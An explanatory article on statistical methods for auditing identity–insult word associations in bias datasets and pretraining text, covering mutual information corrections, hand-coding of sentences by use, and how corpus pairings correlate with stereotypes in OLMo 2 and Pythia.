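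The negative result in the first row of the BOLD table is a sign of the same problem, since true MI is never negative. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, gives a real example. When there were many samples relative to the number of categories, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. When samples were scarce, it averaged 3.739 bits, and the corrected MI fell as low as −3.169 bits. The researchers also tried three more sophisticated corrections, including two designed for sparse tables. These also failed, but "silently", without producing an impossible value that would reveal the error.

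R and C should count only the words that appear in at least one co-occurrence, because a listed word that never does adds nothing to the error. When some combinations are missing from a small dataset, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (R − 1) × (C − 1) with a count of "effective degrees of freedom".

With enough text, the error in the MI estimate becomes negligible. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) mostly reports uncorrected MI because it had many samples relative to the number of categories. An audit of a full pretraining corpus may also have enough samples to skip the correction. With BOLD's lists and ten million co-occurrences, the expected error would be 0.0007 bits. Test sets such as BOLD and StereoSet are much too small to achieve an error that low.

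### The permutation test

Instead of relying on a formula, an analyst can measure how much MI chance produces in the table at hand:

1. List every co-occurrence on its own line, with the identity word in one column and the insult in the other.
2. Shuffle the insult column and leave the identity words where they are. Each word keeps its total, but any link between the columns is now accidental.
3. Recount the table and compute its MI.
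4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and compare the original MI with the shuffled ones.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original. Researchers usually add one to both the number of such shuffles and the total so that the p-value is never zero. The average of the shuffled scores estimates the MI due to chance, and subtracting it from the original score gives a corrected MI. For the invented table, the shuffled scores would average about 0.003 bits and none would come near 0.40. For BOLD, they might average 0.2 bits or 0.9, and readers need that average to interpret the 0.983. Zhang and colleagues say that their code and data are public, so the test should be feasible.

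Neuroscientists use the same method to measure how much a cell's activity reveals about what an animal sees or where it is. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* found that shuffled recordings still appeared to carry information, and more of it when the sample was smaller. The researchers averaged 500 shuffles for each cell and subtracted the average. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used 100 shuffles and counted a result as significant only if it was higher than every one of them. The rule is reasonable, but 100 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.01.

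According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, subtracting the average slightly underestimates the true value when MI is high. The correction is less biased, and matters more, when MI is low, so it is well suited to a figure like 0.044.

Statisticians who compare two ways of grouping the same items have worked out how to calculate the average MI of shuffled tables without any shuffling. Each cell of a shuffled table follows the hypergeometric distribution, which *Fisher's exact test* also uses. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) gives the formula for this average. Unlike the simple correction, the formula is exact even for sparse tables, but it doesn't give a p-value. To help with this, *FastAMI* (2023) describes a standardised score, which is the number of standard deviations between the observed MI and the average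 for random tables.

A quicker test works for tables with large counts. Multiplying MI in nats by 2N gives the log-likelihood ratio for the whole table, which statisticians compare with a chi-squared distribution that has (R − 1) × (C − 1) degrees of freedom. The invented table's ratio is 556, and anything above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. Bâ checked the theory by simulating 2,000 independent two-by-two tables at each of several sample sizes. The average ratio should be 1, and it was 1.05 with 50 observations and 1.00 with 500. The shuffles are safer for a table as sparse as BOLD's.

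The shuffles treat every co-occurrence as separate evidence, just as the tests for single pairs do, so the analyst should remove duplicates first.

Differences between sources can also raise the MI of a mixed corpus. Suppose half the text comes from a forum about immigration and half from one about dating. "Immigrant" and "illegal" will be common in the first, and "woman" and "stupid" may be common in the second, so the combined table can have a high MI even if the words are independent within each forum. Shuffling only within each source keeps this difference in the shuffled tables, so comparing them with the real table shows whether any association remains beyond it.

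A significant result shows only that the mix of words differs between groups by more than chance would explain. RedditBias would easily produce a significant result, because its makers searched for particular attributes with particular groups.

### Normalised MI

The highest possible MI depends on the table, so analysts sometimes divide MI by a maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. For the invented table, the identity words and the insults each have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the normalised MI is 0.40/0.92, or 0.43.

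The two entropies are rarely equal, so normalised MI depends on whether the analyst divides by the smaller, the larger or their average. Suppose there are two equally common identity words and eight equally common insults, and each insult occurs with only one of the identity words. The entropies are 1 bit and 3 bits, and the MI is 1 bit. Normalised MI is then 1.00 with the smaller entropy, 0.50 with the average and 0.33 with the larger. All three are legitimate, so a normalised figure needs to be published with its formula.

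For StereoSet, Zhang and colleagues report only normalised mutual information and don't give the formula. The value for gender words is 0.068 with occupations, 0.049 with adjectives and 0.047 with sentiment words, while the value for religious words with occupations is 0.000. They conclude that gender is the "most entangled" group dimension and that religion has a negligible link with occupations.

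The zero for religion is weak evidence of that. Small samples usually push MI up, so a value of exactly zero suggests there was almost nothing to count. A table with a single co-occurrence always has an MI of zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they attribute two zeros in another dataset to "either scarcity or filtering".

Normalising doesn't remove the upward error either. If 1,000 co-occurrences each joined two words that occurred nowhere else, normalised MI would be 1, its maximum. *FastAMI* describes the same effect when items are sorted into groups, where MI tends to rise with the number of groups and reaches its maximum when every item has its own group. Adding rare words to an audit's word lists therefore tends to raise the score.

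### The published figures

The survey gives MI values for datasets that differ widely in origin and size. They include CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, in which the two sentences differ mainly in the group they mention. UnQover uses templates to generate questions that have no right answer, such as which of two people is a bad driver. BiasNLI is the survey's name for sentence-pair data that includes SNLI, the dataset of rewritten photo captions.

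| Dataset | MI as published | MI in bits | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 1.02 bits | 1.02 | Sizes not given; 9,496 pairs |
| BOLD | 0.983 bits | 0.98 | 58 identity words, 178 trait words |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.441 bits; elsewhere about 2.1 bits | 0.44 or 2.1 | Five kinds of group, four kinds of trait; sizes not given |
| UnQover | 0.48 nats | 0.69 | Not given |
| BiasNLI | 0.3288, no unit; elsewhere 0.23 nats | 0.33 | Five kinds of group, four kinds of trait; sizes not given |
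| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.044 bit | 0.04 | Sizes not given |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | About 0; elsewhere 0.02 nats | 0 or 0.03 | Names and family words with emotion words |
| HONEST | About 0 | None: almost no pairs to count | Sizes not given |
| HolisticBias | None | None: no valid pairs | Sizes not given |
| StereoSet | Normalised only, 0.000 to 0.068 | Not given | Four kinds of group, three kinds of trait |

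Zhang and colleagues sometimes treat this as a ranking of datasets by prejudice, but they report two different values for CrowS-Pairs. They call BOLD's MI modest compared with the 2.1 bits of CrowS-Pairs, yet their section on CrowS-Pairs gives 0.441 bits, less than half of BOLD's MI. Which dataset ranks higher therefore depends on which CrowS-Pairs figure is used.

Both figures for CrowS-Pairs, 0.441 and 2.1, could be correct. The 0.441 is an average over separate tables, one for each kind of group with each kind of trait. Those tables range from 1.04 bits, for gender with personality, down to zero. Combining everything into one table can give a much higher value. Suppose there are two equally large tables, one pairing gender words only with personality words and the other pairing race words only with occupations, and the words are independent within each table. Each table has an MI of zero,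 but the combined table has an MI of 1 bit. The survey doesn't explain where the 2.1 comes from, so this is only a possible explanation.

The two MI figures for BiasNLI are almost certainly the same result in different units, since 0.3288 bits is 0.23 nats. The second figure appears under the heading of another dataset, TrustGPT, so the survey gives no separate MI for that dataset. A reader who missed this would think the survey had measured two datasets and found a stronger association in one. The lists of top pairs given with the two figures do differ, perhaps because one leaves out pairs with fewer than four co-occurrences.

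Zhang and colleagues say that the 1.02 bits for RedditBias is nearly ten times a Wikipedia baseline, which would put the baseline a little above 0.1. But BOLD also comes from Wikipedia, and its MI is 0.983. The survey doesn't describe the baseline, but different word lists and a larger sample could easily account for a gap that large without any difference in prejudice. It also isn't clear whether the 9,496 pairs in RedditBias are co-occurrences or distinct word combinations. If they are co-occurrences, and the lists had 50 and 100 words, chance alone would produce about 0.37 bits.

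The calculations also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the counts for BiasNLI, which usually lowers MI, but they don't mention smoothing for RealToxicityPrompts. BiasNLI and CrowS-Pairs come closest to a fair comparison because they cover the same kinds of group and trait, but one value is for a whole table and the other is an average of several.

An analyst comparing two corpora should use the same word lists, window and smoothing for both, and draw the same number of co-occurrences from each, because otherwise the larger sample would have the smaller error. The analyst should then subtract the average MI of the shuffled tables from each corpus's MI. The corrected MI still does not measure how often writers insult a group, so the analyst should also report the number of insult words per 1,000 mentions of each listed group.

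## Reading the sentences behind an extreme pair

A PMI of 4.01 is a good reason to read the sentences behind it, but it doesn't show what they mean. Hostile writers can produce a score that high, and so can a stock phrase, news coverage of a long trial, or a campaign against the insult.

### Eight kinds of use

In each of these invented sentences, "immigrant" or "immigrants" occurs within five words of "illegal":

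| Use | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Assertion | Immigrants are all illegal, whatever their papers say. |
| Fixed phrase | The bill would let an illegal immigrant apply for a driving licence. |
| News or crime report | Police charged the immigrant with illegal possession of a gun. |
| Quotation | The senator called immigrants "illegal" three times in his speech. |
| Denial | Most immigrants are not illegal. |
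| Condemnation of the insult | Calling an immigrant illegal is cruel. |
| Reclaimed use | I'm an immigrant, I'm illegal and I'm proud. |
| Chance nearness | An immigrant reported her boss for illegal dumping. |

Each sentence adds one co-occurrence to the count, but only the assertion clearly shows the writer's own prejudice. Quotation is harder to classify, because a reporter may repeat the senator's words to expose him, while a supporter may want to spread them. Sarcasm can turn an apparent assertion into a denial. In reclaimed use, members of a group adopt an insult for themselves as a sign of pride or friendship.

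Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, for instance to quote or criticise them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, examined 1,826 pairs of texts, each a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. One statement is "Jews are born greedy", and its reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. People usually have to repeat a stereotype to argue against it, so their replies can raise the PMI of the pairing they object to. Searching for quotation marks won't find all these replies, because people often omit the marks online.

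Readers respond to such differences. In the tests by Lommel and colleagues, people judged 47% of plain statements about their own group abusive. That share fell to 17% when the sentence attributed the same claim to a survey in a journal, and to 8% when it described one named person. It fell only to 40% when the speaker was a group member, as in "We Jews are successful". These sentences contained no openly negative words, so the percentages might be different for insults. Still, they suggest that analysts shouldn't treat every statement by a group member as harmless.

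### Can "illegal immigrant" be prejudiced in itself?

"Illegal immigrant" was a stock phrase in newspapers long before anyone audited RealToxicityPrompts. The Migration Observatory's *Migration in the news* examined 43 million words from British newspapers published between 2010 and 2012 and found that "illegal" was the most common word directly before "immigrants". Scott Blinder of the Observatory told Press Gazette that "nothing else comes even close". *A hostile environment* (Montiel-McCann and Julios-Costa, 2025), a study for the British race equality think tank the Runnymede Trust, analysed 52,990 news articles and 317 parliamentary debates. Between 2019 and 2024, "illegal" was still the word most strongly associated with "immigrants", and in the news articles it had risen from fourth to second place for "migrant".

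The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency whose style guide many newspapers follow, dropped the phrase "illegal immigrant" in April 2013. Colford announced the new rule in *'Illegal immigrant' no more*: "use illegal only to refer to an action, not a person". Reporters could still write "illegal immigration", and could use the old phrase in essential quotations. The AP compared the change to its guidance on mental health, which is to write "diagnosed with schizophrenia" rather than "schizophrenic". It had also rejected "undocumented", because someone without legal residence may have other documents.

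The phrase "illegal immigrant" is arguably weak evidence of a writer's attitude. Many reporters used it because it was the standard term, and the AP had affirmed it as the best choice shortly before dropping it. In AP stories from 2012, a high PMI for "immigrant" with "illegal" would therefore largely reflect the style guide. The AP's decision to drop the phrase was also partly political. The Columbia Journalism Review described it as a concession to advocates for immigrants, who found the phrase offensive.

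However, a phrase can arguably affect readers whatever the writer intended. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, tested this by comparing places where local media relied more or less heavily on AP stories, before and after the AP banned "illegal immigrant". An earlier version of the study, *Media persuasion through slanted language* (2020), found that articles mentioning the phrase fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to others. People exposed to the ban through local media became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies, but their views on other issues did not change.

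*The power of word choice* (2023), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that after the ban, support for increasing border security was 0.8 percentage points lower in counties where newspapers relied more on the AP by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between counties). That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that did not change its wording until 2014, had no such effect. The shift may also have spread between places. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (2026) found that attitudes improved in areas with many Facebook connections to the counties that the ban affected most.

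This is good evidence that the AP's change of wording slightly influenced opinion. It is weaker evidence that the phrase is prejudiced, since people can support border security without disliking immigrants. Reporters also complied largely by leaving out direct references to legal status, so readers may have responded to reading less about illegality rather than to the loss of the label.

After the ban, "illegal immigrant" virtually disappeared from AP stories, which would have sharply reduced the pair's PMI. But the volume of immigration coverage, its political slant, and its balance of positive and negative words did not change. An auditor who compared only the PMI before and after could wrongly conclude that the coverage had become much friendlier.

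A phrase can also mislead through repetition, even if each use is accurate. Blinder and Allen (2016), in *Constructing Immigrants*, note that public opposition to immigration in Britain reflects an image centred on "illegal" immigrants and asylum seekers, although workers, students and family members outnumber them. Allen (2013), in *What kinds of immigrants come or stay*, describes how tabloids applied "illegal" selectively to immigrants who "come" or "stay".

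It seems best to count the fixed phrase separately and compute the PMI with and without it. If the score stays high without the phrase, a style guide can't explain the association. The word list should also separate people from actions, as the AP does, because the wildcard "immigra\*" would match both "immigrant" and "immigration", and "illegal immigration" is common. *Controlling the scale and pace of immigration*, from Lancaster University's research centre CASS, examined 171,401 items from 19 British newspapers published between 2006 and 2015. "Illegal" made up 11.9% of the modifiers of "immigration" and "migration", behind only "mass" and "net".

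### "Muslim" and "terrorist"

The likeliest innocent explanation for the pairing of "Muslim" with "terrorist" is news about attacks, trials and wars. *Sketching Muslims* (Baker, Gabrielatos and McEnery, 2013) examined the words around "Muslim" in 143 million words of British newspaper articles from 1998 to 2009, a period that includes the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the London bombings of 2005. Words about conflict were one of the main groups of nouns that appeared with "Muslim", and the words in this group were unusually varied.

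The most frequent pairs, however, were "Muslim world" and "Muslim community". Neither contains an insult, but Baker and his co-authors argue that newspapers used them to present Muslims as all alike and as different from the West.

News reports can create a false impression even if every one of them is true. Suppose newspapers cover 100 attacks by Muslims and 100 by Christians, and mention the attacker's religion in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. "Terrorist" will then occur near "Muslim" nine times as often as near "Christian", for the same number of attacks. No single article would look prejudiced to a reader. To detect the difference in coverage, an analyst needs to start from a list of attacks and check how often reports about each group mention religion.

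Assertions don't need that comparison. Twenty sentences like "The Muslims are terrorists", the caption from SNLI, would be stronger evidence of prejudice than several hundred court reports. The PMI of 3.75 for this pair in RealToxicityPrompts could come from either kind of sentence, and Zhang and colleagues don't break the sentences down by use.

### Who the words refer to

"A Muslim shopkeeper tackled the terrorist" and "A Muslim terrorist attacked the shopkeeper" add the same amount to the count, but only the second calls a Muslim a terrorist. A count also can't show which person a word refers to in WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing how software interprets pronouns. Like Winogender, it balances the pronouns for each of its 40 occupations, so every PMI between an occupation and a pronoun is zero. Yet in half of the sentences, the pronoun refers to someone whose job fits the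 gender stereotype.

The sentences below follow the WinoBias pattern. Each begins "The physician hired the secretary because".

| Ending | The pronoun refers to | Fits the stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| he was overwhelmed with clients | the physician | Yes |
| she had good references | the secretary | Yes |
| she was overwhelmed with clients | the physician | No |
| he had good references | the secretary | No |

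Suppose a corpus contained only the two stereotyped sentences. "He" and "she" would each occur once with "physician" and once with "secretary", so every PMI would still be zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting only the occupation that the pronoun refers to. This leaves one link between "he" and "physician" and one between "she" and "secretary". Each pair makes up half of the links, compared with the quarter expected by chance, so its PMI is 1 bit.

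With all four sentences in the corpus, even this improved score returns to zero, because the reversed sentences cancel out the stereotyped ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore look at how much the score varies between the two halves, as well as at its average. WinoBias includes the stereotyped half as a test and balances it on purpose, so it is not a prejudiced text. But a real corpus could be balanced because its writers disagree. If half of them insisted that immigrants are criminals and the other half that they are not, the average would hide the disagreement.

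### Adding attitude to the count

Nobody can read millions of sentences, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages widely used for pretraining. They sampled more than 3 million English documents and used up to 100,000 sentences for each identity word.

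The program first searches for 97 identity words, covering race, religion, disability and seven other categories. A small language model then filters out words used in the wrong sense, keeping "Asian visitors" but removing "Asian cuisine". Another small model classifies regard, meaning whether the sentence presents the people mentioned positively, negatively or neutrally. After these steps, the program measures which words are associated with which group.

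The association score combines two ratios and keeps the smaller one:

Score = the smaller of P(w | a) / (average for all groups) and P(r | w, a) / (average for all three kinds of regard)

P(w | a) is the probability that word w appears in a sentence about group a. P(r | w, a) is the share of sentences about group a containing w that show regard r, such as negative regard. Suppose "terrorist" is five times as common in sentences about Arab people as in the average for all groups, and 60% of those sentences show negative regard. The three shares of regard add up to 1, so their average is one-third, and the second ratio, the negative share divided by that average, is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The score is therefore 1.8. It cannot exceed 3, however strong the association, which keeps rare words from reaching extreme values.

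Adding regard made the results much easier to interpret. By frequency alone, the words most associated with "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Israeli". With negative regard included, the list began with "terrorist", "assaults", "wounded" and "bomb". Udagawa and colleagues also checked their results for 53 nationalities against SeeGULL, a published collection of stereotypes. The top 50 words for each nationality included 14% of the negative stereotypes in SeeGULL, compared with 4% when words were ranked by frequency alone. With the top 500 words, the figures were 47% and 25%.

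The small model's word-sense labels agreed moderately with those of Mixtral, the larger language model that had labelled its training examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.59. On the few identity words that the researchers checked by hand, people agreed with each other and with the models about as well, at 0.56 to 0.70. The regard classifier scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, or 0.82 when every category counted equally. But its test answers also came from Mixtral, so these scores mainly measure how well it reproduces Mixtral's labels. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral may itself be biased.

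A sentence can also show negative regard for a group without expressing prejudice against it. The classifier correctly labels "Not every white person is racist" as neutral. It labels a report of three white men who shouted racist comments during an assault as negative towards white people, although the report expresses no prejudice against them. Mixtral's instructions listed illegal activities as a sign of negative regard, so the classifier would probably label most uses of "illegal immigrant" as negative too.

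A plain count of how often two words appear together does not separate negative sentences from neutral or positive ones. One experiment gives a rough idea of the split. The researchers discarded sentences with negative regard until these made up at most 1% of the sentences for each group. The probability of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46% of its original value, so at least 54% of the sentences with that pairing had shown negative regard, and the rest were largely neutral or positive. For "white" with "racists", the probability fell to 18%, so at least 82% of the sentences had been negative.

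### Using software to recognise mentions and reclaimed slurs

Regard classification doesn't show whether a writer is using an insult or quoting it. Gligorić and colleagues asked language models to make that distinction. On hate speech, GPT-4 mistook 20% of mentions for uses and 4% of uses for mentions. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. Newer models may well do better, but even modest error rates can distort an audit. If 25% of the sentences behind a pair really used the insult, a classifier with GPT-4's error rates would report 39%, because it would count a fifth of the mentions as uses. An analyst can correct for this after measuring the error rates on a sample with human labels.

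Reclaimed use is harder to identify, even for people. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs, for Black people, gay people and women. Members of these groups classified each post's use of the slur into eight contexts, including quotation, sarcasm and discussion of the slur itself. Their agreement never exceeded 0.33 on a scale similar to kappa, where researchers consider 0.80 high. Agreement on whether the use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the slur for women, 0.10 for the slur for gay people and slightly below zero for the slur for Black people.

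The annotators disagreed partly because they lacked context. Two of them disagreed about a post on wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The researchers also gave the annotators no training, reasoning that people recruited through AI research groups already understood the task. Chance and colleagues regard the disagreement as a difference of experience within each group, not as error.

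This affects how to read the results of *Policy Over Purpose*, in which Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same posts to eight AI systems and compared the answers with the annotators' majority view. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Definitions in the prompt helped some systems, but partly for the wrong reason. ShieldGemma, for example, improved because it became more lenient towards every post, including the derogatory ones.

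Most of the systems date from 2024, so the results don't show what current models can do. The low scores are also partly due to the labels, because no system can reliably match the majority view when the majority is often narrow. The systems did best on the slur for women and worst on the slur for Black people, and the annotators' agreement followed the same order. Still, flagging every reclaimed use is clearly a failure, however the labels are interpreted.

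### Coding a sample by hand

For a single extreme pair, reading a sample is quick and more reliable than any of these tools. The procedure below is enough to estimate how many of the co-occurrences are assertions:

1. Remove duplicates and draw 200 of the pair's co-occurrences at random. If there are fewer than 200, use them all.
2. Draw another 200 for a comparison pair, such as "Christian" with "terrorist", and mix the two sets so that the coders don't read one group's sentences in a block.
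3. Write a definition of each of the eight uses, with a rule for overlaps. For example, a quotation in a crime report could count as a quotation unless the writer endorses it.
4. Have two people practise on other sentences, then code the sample separately. Show them the whole paragraph, its source and its date, and allow "unclear" as an answer. At least one coder should belong to the group if possible.
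5. Calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences, and publish the original codes along with the final ones.

For RealToxicityPrompts, the coders should read each prompt with its continuation, because a denial or the speaker's name may come in the second half of the sentence.

Suppose the coders read 200 sentences that pair "Muslim" with "terrorist". Both call 40 of them assertions, both call 140 something else, and they disagree about 20, with each coder choosing assertion for 10 of those. They agree on 90% of the sentences, but much of that would happen anyway. Each coder chose assertion a quarter of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they covered:

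Kappa = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

That would be a good result for this kind of judgement. When Lommel and colleagues had a second set of five people judge 200 sentences about each group, the majority votes of the two sets agreed at 0.63 to 0.67. A kappa as low as the agreement on reclaimed slurs would mean that the definitions need work or that the sentences are ambiguous.

If the coders settle half of their disagreements as assertions, the final share, p, is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The 95% margin of error for a sample of n sentences is:

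1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin here is 6 percentage points, so the share in the corpus is probably between 19% and 31%. Reading 800 sentences would halve the margin, but it would not reduce the uncertainty from the coders' disagreements, which could move the share anywhere from 20% to 30% depending on how the coders settled them. An audit should report both ranges. If the coders find no assertions in 200 sentences, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, when the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%.

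The analyst can then turn the share of assertions into a rate. Suppose "Muslim" occurs with "terrorist" 4,000 times in 2 million mentions of Muslims. If 25% of those are assertions, writers call Muslims terrorists about 500 times per million mentions, with a margin of 120 either way. Suppose also that "Christian" occurs with "terrorist" 400 times in 2 million mentions of Christians. If half of those are assertions, the rate is 100 per million. The rate of assertions is then five times higher for Muslims, although the raw count is ten times higher.

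## Comparing the corpus with what a model has learned

A model may not reproduce a prejudice even if half the training sentences behind an extreme pair plainly assert it. To find out, an analyst has to measure the same pair in both the model's training text and the model itself. RealToxicityPrompts can't supply the training-text measurement because it is a test set.

### Designing a fair comparison

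The corpus counts should come from the model's own pretraining text. Most commercial developers keep theirs private, so researchers use open models such as Pythia, which was trained on a public collection called the Pile, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. A random sample of the text is enough if the word pairs are common. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, about 7.6 million tokens, which is few enough to count every pair. They looked for concepts such as gender and marriage inside the model but did not count pairs in the novels, so nobody has yet used it for this comparison. The model's longer passages also contradict themselves, so it is a poor guide to large models.

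The next step is to score the same pairs in the model. There are three common ways to do this:

| Method | What the analyst measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence likelihood | Which of two sentences the model gives a higher probability | Depends on the wording, the length and how common the words are |
| Completion | How often the model finishes an opening such as "The immigrant was" with an insult | Insults may be rare, and somebody has to classify the answers |
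| Choice | Which person the model picks when the question has no right answer | A weak model may favour one answer position |

Yahia and colleagues used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, to test OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters during pretraining. One question describes a janitor and a scientist talking about their careers and asks who failed classes in high school. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The models strongly favoured particular answer letters, whatever the question. BBQ spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so this preference pushes the bias score towards zero and can make a model look fair.

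Sentence likelihoods avoid this and work at every stage of training, but a single pair of sentences can mislead. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are average log-probabilities per token, so a number closer to zero means a more likely phrase.

| Phrase | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
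| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The first row alone suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths, and the second suggests that it associates them with being bad at it. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.15, so the model associates boys more strongly than girls with being good at maths. Stepanova and colleagues tested nine model configurations in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and found such contradictions for 17–30% of the stereotypes. They therefore recommend always testing the opposite trait too, and averaging over several paraphrases.

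They also express the result as mutual information. For each group, they consider only the two phrases and compute the probability of the first one:

q = exp(x) / [exp(x) + exp(y)]

Here x and y are the average log-probabilities of the two phrases after that group's name. The result is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls. If p is the average of q over the groups, then:

MI = the average over groups of { q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q) / (1 − p)] }

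The model's MI is calculated with the same formula as corpus MI, but with the model's probabilities in place of counts and equal weight for every group. In this example it is about 0.001 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. An analyst could compute both for the same groups and traits, but could not compare their sizes directly, because averaging the log-probabilities over tokens pulls q towards one half. MI also has no direction, so a stereotype and its reverse can score the same.

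Measurements of a model's stereotypes must also control for word frequency, because a model gives a rare identity word a low probability in any sentence. In *Social Bias Probing*, Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2024) combined 408 identity words with thousands of stereotypes to make 1.49 million sentences, such as "Catholics are all terrorists". They measured each sentence's perplexity, which is lower for text that is more predictable to the model, and divided it by the perplexity of the identity word alone.

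This division can overcorrect. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a one-token identity word in a five-token sentence gets a fifth of the weight in the average, yet the division subtracts its full effect. A rare identity word can therefore look strongly associated with every stereotype, even if the model gives the stereotype the same probability after every group. This may contribute to their finding that scores varied most between religions. Comparing the probability of the words after the identity word, as Stepanova and colleagues do, is safer because it excludes the identity word's own frequency from the score.

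The choice of test also affects which model looks worst. Llama 2 13B ranked as the most biased of ten models on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but fifth on the test by Marchiori Manerba and colleagues. The smaller of two BLOOM models ranked as the most biased on their test, but sixth on StereoSet and fifth on CrowS-Pairs.

A fair comparison should also include more than one training run. Yahia and colleagues examined ten Pythia models trained on the same text, but with different random initial weights and with the text in a different order. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped sentences that the models preferred varied by only 4 percentage points overall, but for physical appearance it ranged from 46% to 65%. Corpus PMI can't explain this variation, because all ten models had the same corpus.

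### The correlation in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Yahia and colleagues tested the link most directly, by comparing PMI in pretraining text with the preferences of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. For OLMo 2, they counted words in a random sample of the web pages in its training mix. For Pythia, they used the text from the first 10,000 training steps, about 21 billion tokens or 7% of the total.

The test items came from StereoSet and a revised CrowS-Pairs. Each item pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that reverses the stereotype, such as Italy being "full of lazy people" or "full of diligent people". The model's bias score is the share of items for which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. The corpus score for each item is the PMI of the stereotyped pairing minus the PMI of the reversed one, computed with a window of 40 words on either side after adding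 1 to the count of every word and every pair. For example, if "Italy" occurs near "lazy" 40 times and near "diligent" 5 times, and the sample contains 20,000 uses of "lazy" and 5,000 of "diligent", the difference is log₂(41/6) − log₂(20,001/5,001), or 0.77 bits. After smoothing, "lazy" appears near "Italy" about seven times as often as "diligent" does, but mostly because "lazy" is the more common word.

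Adding 1 to every count causes a problem for rare pairs. If neither trait word occurs near "Italy", the difference in PMI depends only on how common the two words are, and the rarer word gets the higher score. A model's preferences also depend on word frequency, so the two measures could correlate even if the model had learned nothing about Italians.

To prevent this, Yahia and colleagues controlled for the frequency of the words the two sentences share, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. They replaced every value with its rank, used regression to predict the PMI ranks and the bias ranks from these four controls, and correlated the residuals. The result, a partial Spearman correlation, is positive if items with a more stereotyped pairing in the corpus also tend to produce a more stereotyped preference in the model.

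The length control matters because even an untrained model can have a lopsided bias score. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the CrowS-Pairs items about religion, probably because of how its tokenizer splits the names of different religions. Pretraining roughly doubled that figure to 43%, but someone who assumed that 50% was neutral would conclude that the model was biased against religious stereotypes.

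The correlation was absent at the start of training. From step 2,000 on, it was positive and statistically significant for both models and both sets of items. In OLMo 2, it rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable through the end of post-training.

Yahia and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each type of bias, including race, gender, religion, nationality, age and disability. For most types in both models, it was positive and its 95% interval excluded zero. They present these results in a chart, without printing the values or discussing the exceptions.

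Some exceptions are unsurprising because several types have few items. CrowS-Pairs has 508 items on race but only 65 on disability, 72 on physical appearance and 11 in the "other" category. With four controls, the 95% margin for a weak correlation is roughly 1.96/√(n − 7), where n is the number of items. That is about 0.09 for race, 0.26 for disability and 0.98 for "other". A real but modest correlation could easily go undetected for disability, and the result for "other" is close to meaningless. The intervals come from resampling the test items, so they leave out uncertainty in the PMI scores.

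The study supports the idea that models pick up stereotypes from word pairings, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Stereotypes are widely shared, so the pairings common in one model's training text are probably common in most English text, and the people who write test items know them too. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), a study of stereotypes in India, found that identity words and traits appeared in the same sentence more often when more annotators considered the pair a stereotype, both in Wikipedia and in the IndicCorp corpus. Normalised PMI showed a similar trend. A useful extra control would be to correlate OLMo 2's preferences with PMI from Pythia's training text, and Pythia's preferences with PMI from OLMo 2's. If those correlations were as high as the ones with each model's own text, the results would reflect English in general more than either model's training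 text. Showing that the text causes the bias requires changing the text and retraining the model.

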